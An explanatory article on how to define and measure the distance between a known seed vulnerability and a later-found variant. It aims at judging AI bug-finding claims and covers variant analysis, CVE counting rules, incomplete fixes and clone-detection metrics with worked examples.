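# Measuring how far a discovered bug lies from its seed vulnerability

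## What is a seed bug, and what counts as a variant of it?

A seed bug is a known software flaw that someone uses as the starting point in a search for similar flaws. The search may turn up the same mistake a few lines away, or a flaw in a different program that shares little with the first beyond a general idea. Security researchers call the new bug a variant if it is similar enough to the seed, but they disagree about how similar it must be. This disagreement matters more now that AI systems run such searches at scale, because a bug that a system found with a close example to work from is weaker evidence of skill than one it found without such an example.

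### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the harm must be to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that data leaks, someone tampers with it, or the system stops working. The program keeps the standard catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE record, has an identifier made of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2020-0674. A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies kinds of mistake. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE category can be the root cause of many CVE records. The root cause of a bug is the mistake in code or design that makes it possible, not the crash or damage that follows.

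A commit is a recorded set of edits to software, and a patch is a change meant to remove a bug. A proof of concept is a small program or input that shows a bug is real by triggering it. The trigger path is the input and the sequence of program steps that lead to the faulty code.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or newly reached code. Fuzzers start from "seeds", which are sample inputs that they mutate. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) instead use "seed" to mean a whole historical bug, which their system starts from and which they also call a reference bug.

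Of these terms, zero-day has the least settled meaning. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of attacks in 2025, uses it for a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Researchers who test AI systems often use it for any flaw that still lacks a fix, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

### How variant analysis works

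Variant analysis uses a known vulnerability "as a seed" to find similar problems, according to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, the manual for a widely used language for querying code. *Variant Analysis*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits that users load into an AI coding agent, breaks the work into five steps. *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018), by Microsoft's security response team, describes a case that shows most of these steps in practice.

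The searcher first works out why the code is wrong. In Microsoft's case, the code added two numbers and then checked for overflow, meaning a total too large for the space reserved for it. It used a common idiom that treats a sum smaller than one of the numbers as a sign of overflow. For small number types, this check never detects an overflow because the compiler silently widens both numbers before adding them. The useless check was the root cause of the bug, whose symptom was memory corruption in Chakra, the Edge browser's JavaScript engine at the time.

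The searcher next writes a search pattern that matches only the known instance. The searcher already knows where that instance is, so this step tests whether they understand the bug. If the pattern fails to match the instance, they have misunderstood the bug, and every later search would repeat the error.

The searcher then loosens the pattern one element at a time and reads all the matches after each change. As a rule of thumb, an earlier version of Trail of Bits' *Variant Analysis* recommends always loosening variable names, but loosening function names and fixed values only where the bug does not depend on them. Microsoft's finished query matched any addition and any comparison that shared a variable, if both numbers were narrower than 32 bits and the code did not explicitly convert the sum back to a narrow type. Trail of Bits advises stopping once more than half the matches are noise.

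The last step is triage, in which someone decides whether each candidate is real by checking whether an attacker could reach the code and control its input.

Microsoft's query matched only the original bug in Chakra, but it found several variants in other Windows components. Searching only the original module is first on Trail of Bits's list of reasons such hunts fail. Another Microsoft query started from a flaw in which Edge kept using a block of memory after a script could have freed it. It found four more variants, all of which the team rated critical.

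The rule about noise also roughly limits how far a pattern search can get from its seed, because each loosening of the pattern brings in more false alarms as well as more distant code. Park and Yun complain that existing tools lose precision when their patterns are broad enough to span different components, and that precise patterns miss a second implementation of the same mistake. Their system, AFuzz, uses AI agents to generalise from the seed. An agent reads the seed bug, states its root cause, proposes other places where the same cause might produce a bug, and tests each proposal by writing and running a proof of concept. In about a month on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, AFuzz worked through about 750 of 3,146 seeds and found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. Seeds from V8 also led it to 19 bugs, one a duplicate, in the engines of Firefox and Safari, where a query written for V8's code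 would probably have matched nothing. Big Sleep, Google's bug-hunting AI agent, had found one of the V8 seeds.

### Narrow and broad definitions of a variant

The steps don't specify how similar a bug must be to the original to count as a variant. Microsoft's definition is fairly strict, in that a variant can be in any codebase but must repeat the original's pattern. Its team first does root cause analysis, then looks for code patterns "semantically similar" to the original vulnerability, meaning code that behaves similarly even if it looks different.

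Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, uses the word "variant" more loosely. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, team researcher Maddie Stone (2021) discusses variants in terms of patches. A correct patch ends all exploitation of the bug, and a comprehensive one applies the fix everywhere it is needed, "covering all of the variants". On this view, a variant is roughly any bug that a comprehensive patch would also have fixed. Stone concedes that one could argue a Chrome bug on the list was not a variant, only an early sign that the component around it needed a closer look.

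A year later, the meaning of "variant" had broadened. In a review of the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) describes variant analysis as looking for vulnerabilities similar to the reported one, for example by searching for the same pattern elsewhere, auditing the affected component more thoroughly, or changing the fuzzers that had missed the bug. Such an audit can find flaws that have no mistake in common with the reported one. Stone is describing an activity rather than defining a variant, and similarity is still the stated aim, but the description includes no test for how similar the vulnerabilities must be. The accompanying list also includes a case of the same bug returning, a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reopened in 2016.

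*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a variant as a semantically equivalent case in another project's code repository. But it also cites more than 17 variants of one database flaw inside a single project, so the requirement of a different repository is evidently not strict.

| Source | What ties the variant to the seed | A different mistake in the same component |
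|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 | A code pattern that does the same thing | Outside the definition |
| Stone, review of 2020 | A thorough repair of the seed would have covered it | Arguable, as Stone concedes |
| Stone, first half of 2022 | Similarity, with no stated test | Within reach of the search |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | The same mechanism sets it off, in similar functionality | Outside the definition |

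The CVE and CWE catalogues do not settle what counts as a variant of a bug. Under the CVE Program's rules, two flaws should get separate identifiers if a developer could fix one without fixing the other. This tests whether the flaws are distinct, but doesn't measure how similar they are. It is also an imperfect test of distinctness. Whoever assigns the identifier can decide whether what remains after an incomplete fix gets a new one or keeps the old one, and products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one identifier. CWE uses "variant" to mean a weakness described very specifically, usually tied to one language or technology, so a bug can belong to a CWE variant without being a variant of any other bug.

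Definitions of a variant agree that it is a distinct bug that resembles an earlier one, usually because both have the same root cause. Beyond that, definitions differ, so two teams with the same understanding of the code can classify the same bug differently, one as a variant and the other as a new discovery.

### How often attackers use variants

Defenders care about variants because attackers use them successfully. Of the 24 zero-days that researchers caught attackers using in 2020, Stone judged six to be closely related to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and for some of these the attacker needed to change only a line or two of an earlier exploit. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 were variants. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports 17 of 41 for the full year, and more than a fifth of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had already used in 2020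 or 2021.

| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of earlier bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The table omits 2021, for which there is a looser measure. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, found that only two of 58 0-days stood out as novel and that the rest resembled publicly known vulnerabilities. One of the two stood out because of its extraordinary exploit, although the underlying bug was an ordinary integer overflow. The figure of 56 out of 58 is not comparable to the variant rates for other years, because resembling a known vulnerability is a much lower bar than being closely related to a particular bug.

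These figures deserve some caution because they rest on the judgment of one small group, whose wording shows that its working definition was changing. The totals also changed, with Stone's 2021 count of 58 rising to 69 by the 2023 review. The figures also cover only detected attacks. Stone raises the possibility that defenders keep seeing familiar patterns because those are the ones they know how to detect, in which case the true share of variants is lower than the counted share.

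The 2022 count seems to be the latest of its kind. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 but did not count the variants, though they note that two of the 90 share identical exploitation conditions with a third bug in image-handling code. Individual cases still turn up. According to Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024*, Microsoft patched a bypass of one of Windows' download warnings in November 2023, but the patch was too narrow, and by December a criminal group was exploiting a new bypass as a zero-day.

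### Why distance matters for judging AI

Published claims about AI systems rarely separate near finds from far ones. Dong and colleagues gave their system eight known vulnerabilities and ran it on 20 projects, then reported more than 20 "zero-day vulnerabilities" from that benchmark and one further case study. The label is fair in that the particular flaws were new, though the system had a written example of what to look for. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) has AI models search the Windows kernel without confining them to one known flaw, and counts a find as a zero-day if its proof of concept still crashes a build nine months newer than the one the models searched. The models found 146 bugs that met this test. The test shows that Microsoft had not yet fixed the bug, but not whether a closely similar bug was already public.

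The phrase "previously unknown" has the same gap. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other common software, some of them decades old. A bug is previously unknown if nobody had reported it, even if an almost identical bug has been in the public record for years. To find a near-identical bug, the system has to recognize a mistake it already has a description of in new surroundings, whereas without a close precedent it has to work out for itself that something is a mistake. Anyone forecasting what these systems will do next needs to know which of the two happened, but a count of zero-days combines them.

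Near finds still matter. The software's owner has to patch a bug however close it is to its seed, and if Project Zero's counts are roughly right, an attacker who could find only close variants would still have had plenty of bugs to exploit in 2022. Near finds also take some skill, even when the distance from the seed is close to zero. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested AI agents on neighbouring commits of the same program, all containing the same vulnerability, and found that success rates varied widely from one commit to the next. In one example, a small edit turned success into failure. An agent that finds a bug in one version may therefore miss the identical bug in the next.

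## In what ways can two bugs be close or far apart?

An obvious way to grade the distance between a seed and a found bug is a four-step scale. The found bug is nearest if it is in the same function as the seed, farther if it repeats the seed's code pattern elsewhere, farther still if the two share only a class of root cause, and farthest if it is in a different codebase.

These steps don't form a single scale, because each measures something different: where the code is, what it looks like, what is wrong with it, and whose software it belongs to. Two pairs of bugs from Stone's review of 2020 show the problem. FreeType, a library that programs use to draw text, had two bugs in the same function, six years apart. They are on the nearest step, although the arithmetic went wrong in a different way each time. Microsoft's and Apple's font software had one bug each, and this pair is on the farthest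 step because the programs are separate. But the mistake was the same, since both programs read a count from the font file without checking whether it was negative. Stone has little doubt that studying Microsoft's bug would help an attacker find Apple's, and it would presumably also help an AI system given Microsoft's bug as its seed.

A bug can therefore be close to its seed in one respect and far from it in another. Grading each respect separately shows this difference, which a single scale would not show.

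### Five dimensions of distance

Location is where the faulty statements are in a program. It is the easiest dimension to grade but a poor guide to the others. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark that compares the bugs AI coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, uses an AI model to remove duplicate bug records. *PROBE* instructs the model not to count two different defects in one function as duplicates. It also warns the model not to rely on matching code, because each record quotes the whole function around the defect, so two unrelated defects can have identical excerpts.

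Form is how alike the faulty statements look. The comparison has to leave out the rest of the function, or form would repeat the grade for location. *VulCoCo* (2025), which describes a method for finding vulnerable copies of code, sorts copies into four types, from strictest to loosest: copies that are identical except for spacing and comments; copies that also differ in names, values and data types; copies with whole statements added, removed or changed; and code that does the same job but looks different. Two functions count as a vulnerable pair only if both still have the same vulnerability. A function and its patched version can look almost identical even though only one of them is dangerous.

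The same mistake can also appear in code that looks different. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, compared patches by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits that turn one text into another. Patches that fixed the same flaw in several branches of a project (versions that developers maintain side by side) were generally far apart by this measure, probably because each branch needed its own adjustments. In one package, version 4 handles a task in one file and version 5 splits it between two, so the two patches follow similar logic but differ in structure.

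Root-cause distance is how different the mistakes behind two bugs are. To grade it, a judge must describe each mistake, and the grade depends on how general the descriptions are. If "the program trusted its input" counts as a root cause, a large share of all vulnerabilities have the same one. A usable description names the operation that went wrong and the condition the code failed to ensure, which is more specific than most weakness categories.

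The trigger path needs its own grade because crashes are unreliable evidence of cause. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a framework for testing fuzzers on the software inside devices, describes a program with two separate buffers that an input can overflow. Overflowing either one corrupts the same variable and later crashes the program at the same spot, so a tool that sorts crashes by location would merge the two bugs into one. A tool can just as easily count one bug as several, because a single bug can crash a program along several paths. The trigger path covers only how an input reaches the fault, not how much of a working attack would have to change.

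Ancestry is whether the two programs share a history. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes recurring flaws mainly to reused code, including hard forks, in which a project splits permanently from its parent. A fork inherits its parent's bugs, whereas in an unrelated program a programmer has to make the same mistake independently. Programmers often do. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that many vulnerable patterns are supported by several independent CVEs, such as the 27 for one pattern around PHP's output command, and that the same class of weakness recurs across programming languages.

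Ancestry can be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues describe a memory leak, CVE-2024-1394, in two packages that descend from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One package has the leak in an extra place because of platform differences, so it is debatable whether the packages' vulnerable code is still "shared".

The table gives one possible ordinal rubric, which is an ordered list of grades with a written test for each. The steps between grades need not be equal.

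| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Same function, or its counterpart in a related program | Another function in the same component | Another component, or no counterpart |
| Form | Faulty statements match apart from names, values and layout | Recognisably the same statements, with some added, removed or changed | No visible resemblance |
| Root cause | Same operation goes wrong for lack of the same condition | Different operations go wrong in the same overlooked situation | Nothing in common at this level |
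| Trigger path | Same route through the program, with different values in the input | Same way in, different route | Different way in |
| Ancestry | Same project | Separate projects with some inherited code in common | No known shared code |

A judge can give each grade without looking at the others, except that a 2 for ancestry requires a 2 for location, because programs that share no code have no counterpart functions.

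### Grading real pairs

The FreeType function reads an image embedded in a font, reserves a block of memory and copies the image into it. In CVE-2014-9665, the code multiplied the image's dimensions to get the size of the block. For a large enough image, the product overflowed and the block was too small. In CVE-2020-15999, which attackers exploited, the error came earlier. The image's header stores width and height as 32-bit numbers, and the code copied them into 16-bit variables. These keep only the remainder after division by 65,536, so a width of 65,540 became 4. The code then sized the block from the shortened numbers but filled it using the original ones.

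Both bugs had the same symptom, a write past the end of the block. The fixes were close too. FreeType's 2014 patch rejected images with more than 32,767 rows or columns, but it checked the values after the code had truncated them, when 65,540 had already become 4. The 2020 patch moved the check a few lines up and applied it to the header's original values. Stone points out that a check in that position would have prevented both bugs, and treats it as the fix for the root cause. On that view the bugs share a root cause, though they have different ones if the root cause is taken to be the operation that failed. The pair gets a grade of 1 because different operations failed, but in both cases the code overlooked oversized images.

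The Windows pair is much closer in cause. The helper process splwow64 runs whenever a 32-bit program prints a document. In both CVE-2019-0880 and CVE-2020-0986, a process with few privileges could send the helper a message that controlled what the helper copied within its own memory and where it put the copy. The later bug uses message type 0x6D instead of 0x75, and the relevant values are at different positions in the message. In the reconstructed code in Stone's review, only the later case limits the size of the copy. Stone calls the later bug a trivial variant.

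The three Chrome bugs are in code that plays copy-protected media on Android, and all three leave a pointer to memory the program has already released. In CVE-2020-6572, which attackers exploited, setting up an audio decoder a second time could bring in a new decryption module. The program could then release the old module while the decoder still held a pointer to part of it. CVE-2019-13695, which a researcher had reported seven months earlier, leaves the same sort of pointer in neighbouring code, after an error that follows a double set-up. Stone considers it essentially the same bug.

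CVE-2019-5870 also begins when the program sets something up twice, this time the decryption service itself. The fault is that the program lists the service twice and later removes only one of the entries. Stone concedes that this bug may not be a variant, and the separate grades show why the case is arguable. The bug matches CVE-2020-6572 in the component and the overlooked situation, but not in the operation that fails or the way an attacker reaches the bug.

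The last pair of bugs is in font software that Apple and Microsoft both forked from Adobe Type Manager more than 20 years before Stone's review. Microsoft's bug (Stone's review gives its number as both CVE-2015-0093 and CVE-2015-0993) was in one operator of the font language, and Apple's (CVE-2020-27930) was in another.

| Pair | Location | Form | Root cause | Trigger path | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
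| FreeType, 2014 and 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows printing, 2019 and 2020 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chrome, CVE-2020-6572 and CVE-2019-13695 | 1 | ? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chrome, CVE-2020-6572 and CVE-2019-5870 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft and Apple fonts | 1 | ? | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A question mark means that Stone's descriptions are not enough to determine how similar the code looks. Another judge might well set some of the other grades one step higher or lower.

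### Why some pairs have no ranking

The five grades can be used to rank pairs of bugs without further assumptions if one pair counts as farther apart than another only when it is at least as far apart on every dimension and farther apart on at least one. This rule produces a partial order, so some pairs cannot be ranked against each other.

The rule does rank some of these pairs. CVE-2020-6572 and CVE-2019-5870 are farther apart than the FreeType bugs, because they are equally far or farther apart on all five dimensions. They are also farther apart than the Windows bugs and the other Chrome pair. The other Chrome pair's grade for form is missing, but it could not exceed 2, so the ranking holds whatever it is.

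Neither the FreeType pair nor the font pair can be ranked as closer overall. The FreeType bugs are closer to each other in location, trigger path and ancestry, but the font bugs are closer in root cause. Filling in the missing grade for form would not change this, because the other dimensions already give conflicting orders.

The rule is strict enough to be annoying. One grade prevents it from ranking the Windows bugs as closer to each other than the FreeType bugs are. The Windows attacker had to send a different type of message, whereas a FreeType attacker could reach the new bug the same way as the old one, with different numbers. Most people would probably still call the Windows bugs closer, since the same mistake occurs twice in almost the same code.

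A weighted sum would remove the gaps. Someone multiplies each grade by a weight for its dimension and adds up the results:

distance = (w₁ × location) + (w₂ × form) + (w₃ × root cause) + (w₄ × trigger path) + (w₅ × ancestry)

Every pair then gets a number, so any two pairs can be ranked unless they tie. The ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the font pair scores 2 for form, the same as the FreeType pair. With every weight at 1, the FreeType bugs are 3 apart and the font bugs are 5 apart. If root cause gets a weight of 4 instead, the FreeType bugs are 6 apart and the font bugs are still 5 apart. The FreeType bugs are farther apart exactly when the weight on root cause is larger than the combined weights on location, trigger path and ancestry, and we can't tell from the code of either pair whether it should be.

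Choosing weights means deciding, for example, how many steps of location equal one step of root cause. A weighted sum also treats the steps within a dimension as having known sizes, but an ordinal rubric only puts the grades in order. If the font pair scores 1 for form, equal weights put the font bugs 4 apart and the FreeType bugs 3 apart. Relabelling the top grade as 5 instead of 2 keeps the grades in the same order, but the totals become 4 for the font bugs and 6 for the FreeType bugs, so the FreeType bugs are now farther apart. Since unrelated ancestry forces the top grade for location, the sum also counts that one fact twice.

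Weights can still make sense for a particular purpose. A vendor asking whether the seed's patch should have covered the new bug might put most weight on location and ancestry. Someone asking what an AI system worked out on its own would put more on root cause. Their rankings of the same bugs could differ without either being wrong.

### When is a find still the seed?

At the lower end of the scale, the search may have only found the seed again. Under one test, from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), two inputs that crash a program reveal the same bug if a single, suitably minimal fix stops both crashes. If the fix didn't have to be minimal, all the bugs in a feature could count as one, because deleting the feature fixes them all.

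Whether FreeType had one bug or two depends on the choice of fix. The 2014 patch stopped one bug and left the other, so they count as two. The 2020 check would have stopped both if applied to the original code, which makes them one bug unless that check counts as more than a minimal fix. *PROBE* avoids this problem with a stricter standard, under which two records are duplicates only if they describe the same defect, even if they share a fix. By that standard FreeType had two bugs, though someone now has to judge what counts as one defect.

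The CVE Program has to decide whether two flaws are separate because that determines how many identifiers it issues. Its current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. In its glossary, the program calls flaws that pass the separate-fix test described earlier "independently fixable". Two flaws pass if they can be fixed separately, even if one fix could also cover both. The FreeType bugs pass because the 2014 patch fixed only one of them.

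Another rule treats a chain of cause and effect as one vulnerability, so that a mistake and its symptom don't count as two bugs. An example is a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow happens first. Under the rules, an issuer should assign one identifier when unsure whether two flaws are independently fixable, but several when unsure whether two products share the vulnerable code. The rules expressly leave the meaning of "independently fixable" to the issuer's judgment.

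Before this test, flaws of the same type in the same version of a product shared one identifier, so a single record could cover many buffer overflows. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the US government-sponsored institute prepared for the Department of Homeland Security, objected that "type" could mean the cause, the impact or the method of attack. It proposed counting independently fixable flaws instead, and the CVE program's rules later adopted that language. Anyone who uses an old CVE record as a seed should therefore check how many bugs it covers.

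Critics also find the new test vague. *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), a post by the code-scanning company Semgrep, contrasts two flaws involving the web protocol HTTP/2. Both affected many products, and no single fix removed either. One received a single identifier for the protocol, while the other received dozens for the individual products. Someone counting identifiers would mistake the second flaw for dozens of separate discoveries.

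### Incomplete fixes and regressions

Most of the hard cases at the lower end come from faulty patches. In CVE-2019-1367, Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine failed to track certain variables while sorting a list. Stone reports that the original proof of concept still worked after Microsoft's patch. A second patch in November 2019, under the identifier CVE-2019-1429, fixed the original bug and the same mistake in a different operation. CVE-2019-1429 therefore covers both the surviving seed and a variant of it.

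The Windows printing bug CVE-2020-0986 had a similar history. Microsoft's first patch replaced the memory addresses in the message with offsets, which changed how an attacker would trigger the bug but left its root cause in place. Microsoft released a more complete patch seven months later, in January 2021, and Stone lists two more identifiers for the bug.

Larger collections show the same inconsistency in whether a faulty fix leads to a second CVE record. From 25,113 CVE records with open-source patches, Qi and colleagues examined 1,646 that list more than one. In 641 of these, the first fix was incomplete and the follow-up stayed under the original identifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 faulty fixes in the Linux kernel with 52 identifiers among them, typically one for the original bug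 and another for what the fix left behind or broke. They searched vulnerability databases for words such as "incomplete", so their sample probably favours follow-ups with their own identifier.

Liu and colleagues also explain why the fixes failed, and the distance between the found bug and its seed depends on the reason. Some developers responded to the crash without understanding its cause, so the original bug survived. Others understood the cause but overlooked similar code. In one case they corrected several file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. The bug found in tmpfs is a near variant, with the same mistake in a new location. A third group introduced a new mistake while repairing the old one. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux patch for CVE-2018-7191 whose developer added a check on the names of network devices but misread what the checking function returned, so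 the kernel rejected most valid names. This new bug has a different root cause, even though it is at the exact spot of the repair.

Regressions, in which a fixed bug comes back, are harder to classify as close or far. Stone (2022) traced one such bug in WebKit, CVE-2022-22620. The code used a saved page state without registering that it was in use, so a script could cause the memory to be freed too early. In 2013, developers fixed every path to this mistake, including one that was not in the bug report. In December 2016, someone refactoring code across 95 files undid the fix for that path. The main change in the 2022 patch repeated the 2013 fix for that path.

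When Stone ran the 2013 test case on the vulnerable version, it did not crash, because the test case took a different route that developers had also hardened in 2013. Someone who compared only the triggers would have called the 2022 bug new, but Stone read the code and calls it the same bug. Checking the CVE catalogue would not have helped, because nobody assigned the bug an identifier in 2013. The CVE program's current rules have no clause for regressions. In practice, regressions can get new identifiers, as the reopened Windows flaw PetitPotam did in 2022.

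Under one possible test, a discovered bug is the same as its seed if the smallest correct repair of the seed's mistake, applied everywhere the seed's original report or patch located that mistake, would also have removed the discovered bug. The path that triggers it doesn't matter. The repair must be correct, rather than whatever the vendor shipped, because a poor patch would otherwise make an old bug count as a new discovery.

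| What the search turned up | Example | Still the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| The old mistake, which survived its patch | CVE-2020-0986 after the first repair | Yes |
| The old mistake, which came back later | WebKit, 2013 and 2022 | Yes, though its return is news to the vendor |
| The same mistake in code that the patch overlooked | Linux, the tmpfs file system | No, a near variant |
| A new mistake that came with the patch | CVE-2018-7191 | No, despite the same location |

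The third row is the least certain. Qi and colleagues cite CVE-2012-6537, in which three functions in one Linux file failed to clear memory before using it. Three separate patches fixed them, all under that one identifier. If an AI system had received only the first patch and found the other two functions, both would count as variants by the test above, but neither would be a new vulnerability according to the CVE record.

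Automated counts seldom distinguish a seed bug that survived its patch from a different bug. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes PAGENT, an AI agent that writes inputs to trigger known bugs. Some of its inputs also crashed the patched version of the program, and it produced almost three times as many of these as any other agent in the comparison. The paper offers two explanations. Either the patch was incomplete, in which case the seed bug remained, or the agent had found a different vulnerability that the patch did not cover. A crash alone does not show which explanation is correct.

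*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how many bugs AI models can find in open-ended searches, identifies each crash by the kind of fault and up to three function names. If a model reaches one defect by two routes, the defect can therefore count twice and raise the model's score. The paper accepts this double counting because tracing every crash to its root cause by hand would take too much work.

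## Can the distance be computed from the code?

Only part of the distance can be computed from the code. A program can quickly compare two bugs' location and form (how their code looks), which also gives some evidence about ancestry. Root cause is harder to compare, because vulnerable code can look almost identical to its patched version and nothing like other code with the same mistake. Most of the available tools come from research on code clones, which are pieces of code that resemble each other. Researchers built them to find unpatched copies of known vulnerabilities, which is easier than measuring how far apart two bugs are.

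### What the four clone types leave out

Researchers call the four kinds of copy described earlier Type-1 to Type-4 clones, from the strictest to the loosest. Unclear boundaries between the types make them hard to use as a scale of distance. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) notes that a 1993 definition of Type-3 allowed only small changes, while later ones put no limit on how many statements a programmer may add or remove. This leaves it unclear where Type-3 ends and Type-4 begins. The usual definitions of Type-4 also require both pieces of code to compute the same thing, and by Rice's theorem, no program can decide this in every case.

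A more basic problem for comparing bugs is that Type-4 compares what two functions do, whereas root cause is about the mistake inside them. A font reader and a network driver can both trust a length field that an attacker controls, yet they aren't clones of any type. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) makes a similar objection to Code Genome, a tool that fingerprints what code does. The tool can recognise Type-4 clones, but it only finds exact matches in behaviour, and recurring bug patterns include more than clones.

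### Fingerprints and patch checks

*VUDDY* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that shows the basic method. The tool splits a program into functions. In each one, it replaces the names of parameters, local variables, data types and called functions with fixed placeholders, then removes comments and spaces. If `a` and `b` are parameters, the function body `return a + b;` becomes `returnfparam+fparam;`. VUDDY stores the length of this text, here 20 characters, and its hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the text does. To check a new program, it looks for functions with the same length and hash as a known vulnerable one. This shows only whether two functions match, not how similar they are.

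Kim and colleagues deliberately kept constants and the order of statements in their comparison. Developers fixed one flaw in Expat, a library that reads XML files, by replacing the constant 0 with a variable, and one in Linux by reordering statements. A comparison that ignored these details would treat the repaired code as vulnerable. Kim and colleagues say SourcererCC, a tool that counts the tokens (names, numbers and symbols) two functions share, also mistakes repaired code for vulnerable code. Many patches only insert an `if` statement, so the functions before and after the patch share nearly all their tokens.

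VUDDY misses a lot because it is strict. In *Tracer*, Kang, Son and Heo (2022) ran it on 273 software packages, and it detected five of 453 confirmed true alarms. That is very few, even though the comparison favours their own tool, which supplied many of the 453.

Later detectors allow looser matches and add a second check. MVP extracts one signature from the vulnerable code and another from the patch. According to *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024), MVP reports code that matches the first signature but not the second. It builds the signatures by slicing, which keeps only the statements connected to the statements of interest. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that MVP found 97 new vulnerabilities. *MOVERY* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to copies that developers have since modified.

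A patch check matters for measuring distance even when the bug is already known to be real, for the same reason that detectors need one. If a measure gives vulnerable code and its repair nearly the same score, the score depends mostly on the surrounding code and hardly at all on the mistake.

### A small example with numbers

The simplest graded measure is Jaccard overlap. If A and B are the sets of distinct tokens in two pieces of code, then

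J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard distance = 1 − J(A, B)

The top of the fraction counts the tokens that appear in both pieces, and the bottom counts the tokens that appear in either.

Suppose the seed is a loop that should set n items to zero but sets one too many:

`for (i = 0; i <= n; i++) a[i] = 0;`

The repair deletes one character, turning `<=` into `<`. A renamed copy uses `k`, `len` and `buf` in place of `i`, `n` and `a`. A rewritten version makes the same mistake in a different style:

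`p = a; while (p <= a + n) *p++ = 0;`

The seed has 13 distinct tokens. The renamed copy shares ten of them, and together the two have 16 distinct tokens, so the overlap is 10/16 and the distance is 0.38. If a tool first replaces every variable name with the same placeholder, as VUDDY does for local variables, the seed and the copy become identical.

| Compared with the seed | Still has the bug? | Distance with original names | Distance with placeholders |
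|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | Yes | 0.38 | 0 |
| Repaired loop | No | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Rewritten loop | Yes | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Placeholders solve the problem of renaming, but the other two rows are still in the wrong order. The repaired loop is much closer to the seed than the rewritten loop is, even though the rewritten loop has the seed's bug. In a real function, the repair would add very little distance. If the function had 100 distinct tokens and the repair replaced one of them with a new one, the overlap would be 99/101 and the distance 0.02. If both `<=` and `<` also appeared elsewhere in the function, the repair would not change the set of tokens, and the distance would be zero.

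Real cases show the same weakness. Qi and colleagues took vulnerabilities that developers had to patch in several places, gave two clone detectors the first patch, and tested whether they could recognise the flaw in the other places. Both tools struggled, possibly because the places differed substantially, even though all the patches for each vulnerability belonged to one CVE record.

### Comparing what the code does

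Tracer, from 2022, was an attempt to get past the text. It follows untrusted data from where the data enters a program to where it could do harm, for example as the size of a block of memory. It then counts the operations along the way and compares the lists of counts by cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers x and y,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

cosine distance = 1 − cos(x, y)

Here x · y means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖x‖ is the square root of x · x. Lists with the same proportions score 1, and lists with no operation in common score 0.

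Kang and colleagues compare a bug in the image editor GIMP with one in libXcursor, a library for mouse pointers. Both programs read two numbers from a file, multiply them without checking for overflow, and use the result as a memory size. The code looks quite different, but the counts are similar, at (1, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1), because libXcursor's path lacks only a subtraction and a division. The similarity is 25 / (√27 × √25), or 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. Tracer's small distance fits the bugs' shared root cause, whereas comparing the text of the code would put them further apart.

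The score can also overstate similarity. Tracer gave a perfect 1.0 to the match between a bug in the diagram editor Dia and a short teaching example of integer overflow. In Dia, the dangerous number passes through four functions, and one of the calls is indirect, so a reader can't tell from that line alone which function runs next. Kang and colleagues reasonably count this match as a success, since the root cause is the same. But a distance of zero leaves out most of what a discoverer would have to work out to get from the textbook example to the Dia bug.

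Low scores are also hard to interpret. A real bug in mdadm, a Linux tool for managing disks, scored only 0.16 against the most similar known flaw. The bug may be unlike anything in Tracer's database, or the counts may not reflect a resemblance that a person would see.

### Embeddings and model checks

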